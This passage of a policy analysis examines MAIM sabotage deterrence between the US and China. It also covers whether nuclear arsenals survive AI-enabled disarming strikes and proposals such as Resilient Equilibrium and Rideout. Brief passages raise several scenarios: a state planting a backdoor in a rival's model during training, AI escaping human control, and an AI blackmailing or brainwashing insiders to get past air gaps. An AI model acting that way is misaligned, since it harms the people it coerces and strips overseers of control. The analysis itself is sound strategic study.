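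Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the leading state could deter the sabotage. They note that the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would probably be even riskier. Chinese leaders might accept an uncertain future risk of American domination rather than risk a nuclear war now.

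The RAND analysts doubt that the threat is feasible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If they are right, a leader who wanted to shut down the other country's AI by force would have to choose between a partial attack and a nuclear one.

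Hendrycks and Khoja reply that military attitudes can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies already spy routinely on rival AI projects, and cyber forces need little reason to prepare attacks on data centres. A threat also doesn't have to be precise to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive. No rival has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid.

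This example shows that vague threats can work, but it poses a problem for MAIM. The threat that protects the power grid could also protect data centres, especially if an attacker tried to disable them by cutting off their electricity. The threat would then deter the saboteur, and the American project would go ahead.

The objection therefore applies strongly to missile strikes and only weakly to spying and quiet sabotage, which states already do to each other. However, the methods that a state would dare to use are also the least likely to stop a determined project, which weakens the case for MAIM. Developers can restart a hacked training run from a saved copy. A large physical attack would do more damage, but the attacker could not count on surviving the response.

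IAPS describes a possible way out of this dilemma. China could plant malicious code in an American model during training, or claim to have done so. If American commanders could not rule it out, they might not trust the model with weapons or military planning, and the United States would have trouble turning its lead into power. This would be much safer than bombing a data centre, but it might fail completely if American engineers became good at checking their models or if commanders decided the claim was a bluff.

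### Would the leading state back down?

Sabotage would achieve little if the leading state absorbed it and carried on. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might resist this deterrence by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardening its data centres, and hiding its progress so that China would not know where or when to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements about red lines and escalation.

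Domestic politics could have the same effect. An American president who slowed down AI after a Chinese threat would seem to have given in to blackmail, even if a settlement was in the national interest. China has also issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, as IAPS notes, so American officials might not take a new one seriously. Small attacks could convince them that the threat was serious, but could also make it harder for either government to compromise.

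IAPS puts rough probabilities on the argument. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, IAPS gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM correctly describes events.

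The other 75 per cent covers three very different outcomes. In 30 per cent of cases, China would not expect to lose its power. In 28 per cent, it would expect to lose its power but fail to delay the American project seriously. The last 17 per cent is the most dangerous, because China would damage the project and the United States would refuse to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them would move the totals a lot. Still, they show why somebody could think MAIM is both a fairly plausible prediction and a frightening policy.

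Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question. IAPS compares a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown and an unopposed American race. People who think AI will probably escape human control without a long pause have a strong reason to prefer MAIM, even with some physical attacks, while those who think the control problem is manageable and nuclear war is the greater danger have a strong reason to reject it.

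### Would the doctrine make war more likely?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that such threats would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each country would watch the other's AI development with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and neither could be sure when the dangerous moment had arrived. A country could also escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

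Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their critics are blaming MAIM for problems that any race to superintelligence would cause. States would fear sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence even if nobody had written *Superintelligence Strategy*. In their view, an agreed escalation ladder and some inspections would make such a race less likely to end in war. They also think MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can build a more reliable arrangement.

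The strength of this answer depends on what governments would do otherwise. If they are bound to see superintelligence as a threat to their survival, they would do better to discuss sabotage calmly in advance than to improvise it in a crisis. But Mazarr reports that neither side currently seems to think this way, and that most Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. In that case, a public American doctrine of attacking dangerous AI projects could make China fear something it had not been worrying about. IAPS lists raising China's concern about a race as one of the steps a supporter of MAIM might take.

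Some of the stabilising measures are good ideas whatever one thinks of MAIM. Building data centres away from cities would make an attack less deadly, and talking to the rival about red lines would make a misunderstanding less likely. But preparing attacks and keeping projects vulnerable make the threat more effective, so the RAND objection is much stronger against those two measures than against the others.

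Keeping projects vulnerable can also make ordinary protection look like a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state did so anyway and refused to negotiate, they would take this as confirming that its intentions were belligerent. But a company might move a data centre underground or tighten its security because it was worried about terrorists. A rival state would have to guess the reason, and might feel pressure to attack while it still could.

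The Cold War offers a partial precedent for agreed vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that tightly limited missile defences, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Both countries left their cities exposed so that neither could hope to win a nuclear war, but they continued to hide and protect the missiles and submarines they would use to retaliate. MAIM, by contrast, would require states to expose the projects they expect to make them powerful.

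Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides staying ready to strike first. He would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and to make themselves harder to hurt. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary limits unless they could detect and stop a violation. They have a point, since a promise not to attack does little to reassure a state that expects to be defenceless in a few years.

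### More than two states

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their overall strategy "multipolar", and Hendrycks and Khoja want red lines and inspections to be multilateral. Any state with the means to sabotage an AI project could take part. They argue that even an ally would be gravely concerned if its partner began a recursion, because an AI that escaped control would threaten allies as well as enemies.

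Russia has no frontier AI project, so threats to such projects cannot deter it, and the malfunction in MAIM would not be mutual. IAPS suggests that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. The United States would have to offer Russia something, perhaps a share in the benefits of AI, or threaten something that Russia does have.

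Each additional state also adds relationships that governments have to manage. Two states have one relationship between them, five have ten, and the nine nuclear-armed states have 36. States could disagree about which projects are intolerable, and a move that reassures one, such as sharing advanced models with an ally, could alarm another.

Sabotage would become harder to attribute with more rivals. If a training run failed mysteriously and there were only two serious rivals, the victim would have one obvious suspect, but with five it might not know whose red line it had crossed or which government to negotiate with. A third country could also attack in the hope that the United States and China would blame each other.

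Hendrycks and Khoja's reply about attribution is in tension with their aim of using early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project down, but a warning is not much use if nobody knows who sent it. A state that wants to send a clear warning has to admit to the attack and risk retaliation.

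## The view that nuclear weapons will still deter a state with superior AI

Racing for superintelligence and threatening to sabotage it both make the most sense if superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the Perry World House collection, he argues that a state with far better AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the fear of coming second does not justify an all-out race or an attack.

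Before 1945, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do as it liked with the enemy's cities. Fearon borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons removed this step, because a missile can destroy a city while the army defending it is undefeated. Even a state that has lost every battle can destroy the winner's cities, as long as some of its missiles still work. A larger economy or a fleet of highly intelligent drones would help a state win battles but would not remove this danger.

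Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy. A country like that once needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a great power. Fearon argues that its own nuclear weapons now make it quite secure, and that America's thousands of extra warheads have given Washington no noticeable power to make it disarm. The example is weaker than it looks because North Korea survived for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, with Chinese support and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. But it does show that a huge advantage in wealth can achieve little against a nuclear state.

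Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. For example, if a much stronger country tried to overthrow Kim Jong Un, Kim would have everything at stake and the invader far less. Advanced AI would make a country stronger and more skilful, but it would not make the country care more about the outcome.

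This reasoning fails if AI lets one state disarm the other. In a November 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, described three ways to do this: destroy the weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker knows where to aim. Submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles are much harder to hit.

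Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might find them by combining many faint clues. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, for example, and a moving submarine can leave a slight wake that radar satellites might detect. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Hendrycks and colleagues call the possible result a "transparent ocean".

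Researchers disagree about how soon submarines could become easy to find, partly because they consider different time spans. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), which summarises an Australian study of the next 30 years, judged that submarines' advantages were likely to disappear. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics, and found no meaningful threat to submarines in the near term. Only the use of AI to process recorded sound improved detection, and the improvement was modest. Both could be right, in which case the question is whether superintelligence could achieve 30 years of progress in a few years.

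Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can also use new sensors to detect whatever is hunting its own submarines. This suits Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines fairly close to home. Submarines can use decoys that play recordings of their engines. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that, as a last resort, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot go.

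AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Spy satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and armies parade their launchers in public, which provides pictures to train on. Speed matters because a launcher can move after it is seen. Half an hour after a sighting, a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. After three minutes, the circle is only about 28 square kilometres, and an attacker using nuclear weapons could bombard it with far fewer warheads.

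The launchers' crews have cheap ways to respond. They can put netting over roads, build dummy launchers, move under cloud, or drive faster, since doubling their speed quadruples the area an attacker must search. They can also choose their next hiding place by rolling dice, and Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not predict that choice because it would lack the necessary information. These measures might take weeks or months, whereas a new missile submarine takes most of a decade. Even Pimpale, who thinks AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, accepts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that defenders could build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly.

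Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues more generally that better computers cannot guarantee a complete picture of an enemy's forces. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in a review of his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*; the review has the same title. One of the reasons is that some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. An analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore, but any data that might support the theory could also be false.

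Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems get harder as they get bigger. It applies to sensor fusion, which combines reports from many instruments into one picture. If three kinds of sensor each pick up 20 faint contacts in the same stretch of sea, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the contacts across sensors. A good program doesn't try them all, but computer scientists don't expect any method to be both fast and exact in every case. More sensors help rule out some false pictures but increase the computation needed.

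Lin sees two gaps in this argument. The theory concerns the worst case, and the problems that arise on real battlefields may be easier to solve. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much quicker to compute. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the best possible route is a hard problem.

These objections are strong for ordinary battles but weaker for a disarming strike. A general who finds nine-tenths of the enemy's tanks will probably win, but if a disarming strike misses a tenth of the enemy's submarines, the survivors may destroy several of the attacker's cities. The defender will also try to make its forces hard to find. As Lin notes, it knows those forces and can test its tricks against them, while the attacker has to guess.

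Geist expects AI to be especially useful for deception. A review of his book in the journal Insight Turkey describes his "fog-of-war machines", which combine fake images, false signals and radar tricks to mislead an enemy. Hendrycks and his co-authors use almost the same phrase for a technology that could undermine stability by hiding a state's intentions. Both uses are plausible, because deception that hides a submarine could also hide preparations for an attack.

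### Cutting off the order to launch

An attacker might target the network that controls the weapons rather than the weapons themselves. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, including early-warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and also the most uncertain. It would need no new satellites or missiles, so it could be ready much sooner than the alternatives. Even a short interruption to the network could give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

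Fearon's main remedy is the air gap, which physically separates a computer system from outside networks. Air gaps help, but the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges even though the machines controlling them were not connected to the internet. Armies can tighten their rules about memory sticks and visiting technicians in days, but replacing vulnerable equipment takes years.

Fearon also considers an AI that gets around air gaps by brainwashing or blackmailing insiders. He admits he has no answer, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. This dismisses the danger too quickly, because spies have recruited insiders with money and threats for centuries, and an AI that was very good at this could do serious damage without brainwashing anyone.

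Hackers would still face practical problems. Nuclear networks are among the best protected in the world, and they include backups that run different software. Malware that sits in one for months may be discovered, and the victim could mistake it for the start of a war. Hackers also cannot test the malware on the real network, so they have to build a replica from incomplete information.

Some arrangements for retaliation do not depend on the network. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its sensors indicated that an attack had killed the leadership.

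Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that the United States could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would do less to prevent retaliation. States could also rig missiles to fire unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop them. Other countries could copy these measures quickly, but Goldstein and Salib call them extraordinarily dangerous because they would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

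### Encryption

Submarines and mobile launchers have to receive some orders by radio, so Fearon's argument relies partly on encryption. He would be surprised if nobody could make these radio links impenetrable, for example by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

Encryption methods can fail suddenly, however. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Their program defeated the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Experts had studied SIKE for years without finding the weakness, and a superintelligence might find others like it.

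The US standards agency, NIST, guards against such surprises by choosing methods based on different kinds of mathematics, so that a single discovery is less likely to break them all. Its main standards for resisting quantum computers rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, but it has also chosen methods that don't use lattices.

SIKE and these standards are all forms of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never shared a secret communicate safely or check each other's signatures. A submarine crew can collect secret keys before leaving port, so it needs public-key cryptography much less.

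The printed codes are safer still. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that an encrypted message reveals nothing about its content, even to a computer with unlimited power, if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Launch orders are short, so a small booklet could hold enough codes for years. A spy could steal the booklet or an enemy could jam the radio, but no advance in mathematics would help them do so. The failure of SIKE is therefore a good reason to doubt any particular encryption method, but it gives little reason to think that AI could read or forge every launch order.

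### Stopping the missiles

A state with a near-perfect missile defence would not need to find every weapon or block every order. The defence would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads within about half an hour.

Pimpale puts America's current defence against long-range missiles at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If the United States fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be only 63 per cent, assuming the interceptors fail independently. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

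AI could help missile defence by predicting trajectories, designing lighter interceptors and recognising decoys. But it would need reliable data to recognise decoys, and rivals can hide that data or falsify it during missile tests. The hardware would also take years to build, and rivals could see it being built. Winter-Levy mentioned American plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

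During the Cold War, missile defence mostly encouraged the other side to build more weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, and added decoys, partly to overwhelm such defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to defend only two areas, and in 1974 they reduced this to one, with at most 100 interceptors. The United States shut down its only site in 1976, after a few months of full operation.

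When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it said it was worried about attacks by smaller states, but Russia saw a threat to its own deterrent. Fearon thinks this contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can approach a coast while avoiding missile defences. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018, almost 16 years after the American withdrawal. A state trailing in AI could not wait that long for a new weapon if its rival's defences improved within two or three years.

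But it would have quicker options, such as adding decoys to existing missiles or using hypersonic missiles that change direction unpredictably. Fearon also suggests smuggling small nuclear bombs into the rival's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. This might work against a perfect missile shield, but it would be terrifying, because a bomb hidden in a foreign city could be stolen, discovered or set off by mistake.

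### How certain an attacker would need to be

Suppose a state has 12 missile submarines and 200 mobile launchers. An attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. These are extremely good odds for each target. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that nothing survives is:

0.95¹² × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54 × 0.13 ≈ 0.07

The attacker has about a 7 per cent chance of complete success and a 46 per cent chance of missing at least one submarine. To have a 99 per cent chance of complete success, it would need an average chance of about 99.995 per cent of destroying each of the 212 targets.

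Independence is a big assumption, however, because one failure could affect many weapons at once. If the attacker also has a 50 per cent chance of disabling the command network for long enough to find and destroy every surviving weapon, its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 7 to 54 per cent. That chance falls to 31 per cent if the submarine crews have orders to fire without hearing from the capital, because the attacker then has to destroy every submarine even when the network is down.

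| Assumption | Chance that the attacker escapes retaliation |
|---|---|
| All outcomes are independent | 7% |
| The same, but the defender has 400 launchers | 1% |
| 200 launchers, and a 50% chance of disabling the command network | 54% |
| The same, but submarines can fire without new orders | 31% |
| All submarines share one fate and all launchers share another | 94% |

The last row keeps the original odds for each weapon but assumes the attacker has one tracking method for submarines and another for launchers, each of which works on every target or on none. The difference between 7 and 94 per cent comes entirely from how failures are connected. A nuclear state therefore has good reason to use several kinds of weapon, hidden in different ways and controlled through different channels.

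Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. A single mistaken assumption about decoys might ruin the whole plan, and the attacker could not discover the mistake by rehearsing against the real submarines. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. A president who did would still risk losing several cities if the system was wrong.

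Some strategists think an attack could be worthwhile without destroying every weapon, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. According to Winter-Levy, American policy has long been to have the ability to destroy many of an enemy's nuclear weapons, to limit the damage the enemy could do. Most academics reply that the remaining damage would still be unbearable. The size of the arsenal makes a big difference. Destroying 90 per cent of Russia's usable warheads would leave about 440, more than either France or Britain could fire at full strength. Destroying the same share of China's would leave 62, which a missile defence would have a better chance of stopping.

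### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case against Fearon's view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming a nuclear state has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines, and perhaps 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could build a working first-strike capability in two to five years.

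Pimpale illustrates the point with a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile. At those prices the defence loses, since the attacker can always afford another missile. The defence would win if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he predicts would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and decoys would be cheaper than either.

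Even a tenfold reduction may be optimistic. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, mostly for making and launching rockets. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them, so AI could lower production costs too. But factories, fuel and test flights would still cost money and take time.

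Pimpale's argument about surprise is stronger. In peacetime, countries keep many of their submarines in port and their mobile launchers at known bases. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, but he thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response.

In the earlier example, suppose only three of the 12 submarines are at sea and the 200 launchers are parked at ten bases, each of which the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying. If the attacker can also destroy everything in port, its chance of complete success rises from 7 to 78 per cent. This is especially relevant to China, which keeps only a small share of its warheads deployed with its forces. If China knew it was in danger, it could reduce the risk within days by moving launchers out of their bases and sending submarines to sea.

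More accurate missiles might also make leaders more willing to attack. Pimpale argues that greater accuracy would allow much smaller warheads, which could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders would still have to start a nuclear war relying on an untested plan.

### A sudden leap, or an unexpected one

If AI improves fast enough, a defender may not have time to respond. Winter-Levy suggests comparing how quickly the leader turns AI progress into military advantage with how quickly its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, its rivals become vulnerable for a while, even if they could have protected themselves given another year or two.

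A nuclear state does not always promptly fix a weakness in its forces. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Winter-Levy says the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

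A sudden improvement in software would be the hardest to notice. Thousands of new interceptors would be visible in orbit, whereas an AI that extracted much more information from existing satellite images and radio intercepts might leave no sign. Mobile launchers and command networks are therefore more exposed to a fast takeoff than submarines, because finding submarines would probably require a lot of new equipment at sea. Armed forces would still need time to test the AI, change their plans and train people to use it.

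Superintelligence might also discover a way to threaten nuclear deterrence that nobody has thought of, a possibility that Hendrycks and his co-authors list under "unknown unknowns". Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is safe. But racing for such powers would not make much sense either, because people could not trust even their own government with them.

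This is a fair complaint about the debate, but it doesn't make surprises less likely. At the start of 1938 nobody had discovered nuclear fission, and seven years later the United States had an atomic bomb. More recently, experts looked for weaknesses in SIKE and missed one.

However, a cryptographer can use a computer to check an attack before relying on it, while no one can check a disarming strike without launching it. A superintelligence would probably plan much better than people can, and years of success elsewhere might give its owners good reasons to trust it, but they would still be relying on its judgment about hidden weapons whose owner was trying to fool it. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest for large, varied arsenals on patrol, and much weaker for a small arsenal that is mostly parked at its bases when AI suddenly improves.

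### What nuclear weapons would not protect

Even a perfectly secure arsenal protects only what its owner would plausibly risk a nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib point out that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They expect a state with superior AI to win more wars of this kind, and perhaps start more of them, while avoiding direct attacks on nuclear-armed rivals.

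Fearon accepts a version of this. He thinks AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its nuclear-armed opponent, and he particularly worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Over time he expects AI to favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. But the first country to use it well might gain a lot before others caught up.

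A state that lost the AI race could therefore remain safe from conquest and still lose much of its influence abroad. Goldstein and Salib write that the United States, in that position, could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. They doubt, for instance, that it could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

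## The view that restraint and resilience are safer than threats of attack

Supporters of MAIM want the fear of sabotage to hold back dangerous AI projects. Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, both at RAND, worry that fear would start a war. A government that attacks a rival's AI will act on its beliefs about that AI, which may be wrong, so Mazarr and Mueller look for policies that would give each side less to fear.

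In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained how fear alone can cause violence. In his example, a man hears a noise at night, takes his gun downstairs and finds a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar may want only to leave, and the man may be happy to let him. But each might shoot because he expects the other to shoot first, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

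Preparing to attack data centres would put governments in much the same position. A missile that can hit a data centre can also hit an airbase. Malware that could cut the power to a training run could also black out a city on the first day of an invasion, and a state that found the malware in its grid could not tell which use its rival intended. If the rival had announced a doctrine of attacking AI projects, the state would have more reason to assume the worst.

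The United States would lose the most if such attacks became normal, because it hosts far more AI compute than any other country. Some Americans want to attack Chinese data centres anyway. Collins (2026) reported in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* that a former Obama administration official had proposed doing so. The proposal is not American policy, but Chinese planners can read it.

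### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too unpredictable for even a very intelligent machine to master quickly, and that new discoveries will still need testing and manufacturing. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can disarm the other.

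He expects the serious dangers to be separate incidents, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen, hackers using AI to attack infrastructure, or an AI system causing unintended harm. Threatening Chinese data centres would do little to prevent most of these.

Under his plan, the United States would adopt a formal doctrine of not attacking China's AI progress, and China would ideally do the same. The two countries would cooperate against dangers they both fear, especially AI-assisted biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate other countries. American intelligence agencies would give foreign AI priority over foreign armies and get better at identifying who was behind an attack. The country would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.

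Most of the effort would go into resilience. The government would disperse, hide, harden and defend parts of the AI industry, and keep spares. It would also strengthen cybersecurity, train the public, and prepare essential services to keep working when some of their systems fail. America is still far from this level of resilience. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to the country's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

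India and Pakistan have kept a promise like Mazarr's. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. In January 1992 they began exchanging annual lists of those installations, and they continued after fighting a war at Kargil in 1999. But each had a bomb, or nearly had one, when they signed, so sparing the other's installations did not mean accepting defeat. A state that expects a rival's AI project to leave it defenceless would give up much more by promising not to attack that project.

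Under Mazarr's plan, if both countries invest heavily enough to avoid falling behind, they are still racing, whatever they promise each other. He can accept this because he expects progress to be gradual. The advice to avoid falling behind is also much easier for the United States to follow, because China is already behind in compute.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, a force with second-strike capability can survive an attack and still retaliate. A RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter warned in the early 1950s that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground at their overseas bases. Leaders with a force this vulnerable are under pressure to use it before they lose it. Missiles in submarines and hardened silos, which entered service in the early 1960s, gave American leaders more time to find out whether a warning was real.

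Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI. Under their strategy, Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and learn to respond quickly to whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals developed. It could start on both without China's consent, which makes Rideout easier to begin than an agreement. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or to slow it down.

An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the practical steps. The government would harden and disperse infrastructure, build backups and protect key personnel. It would also create a Strategic AI Response Agency, along with a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch rivals' projects for dangerous military uses. Both would work with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office.

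The reviewer reasonably doubts that all this would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, or that new agencies would speed anything up. The reviewer also sees a contradiction, because Frelinger and Mueller criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they rely on an intelligence centre to notice dangerous AI applications in time.

This objection is fairly weak because the two tasks are so different. A new missile defence must be tested and deployed, which spies and satellites can observe. Mistakes also do less harm under Rideout, where a false alarm might lead a state to waste money on an unnecessary countermeasure, than under MAIM, where it might lead to an attack on another country. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which a state could build and use without any visible deployment.

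### Three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three groups. A state can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make leaving the project alone more attractive.

Suppose, for example, that a trailing state values leaving the project alone at 40 points and a successful attack at 80. A failed attack leaves it at 40, and expected retaliation subtracts 20 points whether or not the attack succeeds. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the 40-point gain exceeds 20, which requires a chance above 50 per cent.

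The leading state can make an attack likely to fail by shooting down missiles, hiding or hardening its facilities, and spreading computing across many sites, including some in allied countries. It pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and the extra security may slow its own research. An attacker can also look for gaps in the defences. Some attacks, such as trying to hack a developer or bribe an employee, are cheap enough that they may be worth trying even if they will probably fail.

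Mueller also includes a first strike on a potential attacker's weapons in this group, because it would reduce the chance of a successful attack. Such a strike could easily start the war it was meant to prevent.

Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But the threat has to be believable, and threatening only the attacker's AI industry may not be enough. If the two countries destroyed each other's data centres, China would lose far less compute than the United States, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen.

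A threat of nuclear retaliation against a small or ambiguous attack is hard to believe, and a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous may ignore any threat. A state can make retaliation more believable by placing data centres near cities, where an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend placing them away from cities, because they want sabotage to be possible without a major war.

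The leading state could make restraint more attractive to rivals by sharing technology, letting them see more of its work, or bringing other countries into its project. Mueller suggests that even a group that excluded China might reassure Beijing if American allies had a moderating influence. These measures can strengthen a rival, however, and the leading state could break its promises of future benefits. The measures work best when the benefits keep coming and would stop if the rival attacked.

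Fear can matter as much as the odds of success in a decision to go to war. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, when leaders who felt strategically desperate chose a disastrous war. The table shows the example above with one number changed at a time.

| Situation | Value of leaving the project alone | Cost of attacking | Chance of success needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | Above 50% |
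| Stronger threat of retaliation | 40 | 40 | No chance is high enough |
| Successful reassurance | 60 | 20 | No chance is high enough |
| The trailing state expects to be dominated | 0 | 20 | Above 25% |

Suppose the leading state moves its best chips underground and stops publishing research, which cuts an attacker's chance of success from 60 to 40 per cent. This prevents an attack if the rival still values leaving the project alone at 40. But the rival may conclude that the leader is preparing to dominate it. The value of leaving the project alone then drops to zero, and a 40 per cent chance of success is enough to justify an attack, so the leader's precautions have made one more likely.

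Mueller replies that most protective measures add little offensive power. This is true of a backup power line or a better way to trace hackers, and he is right to recommend such measures whatever else a state does. His reply is less convincing for the AI project itself, because the rival fears the project. Secrecy is probably the most alarming form of protection, since it leaves the rival to imagine what the leader is hiding. Spare capacity at known sites would be less alarming.

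Mueller would start by having experts look for weaknesses in the AI industry as an attacker would, and by talking to China about shared risks. He also wants the leading state to stop exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces. In principle the state would give up nothing by doing this, but AI companies attract investment by making dramatic predictions, and the government cannot easily quieten them.

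### An agreement to limit or halt dangerous AI

Some researchers think lowering fear will not be enough while countries continue to build more powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe whichever country builds it, and sees the danger of war as another reason to stop development.

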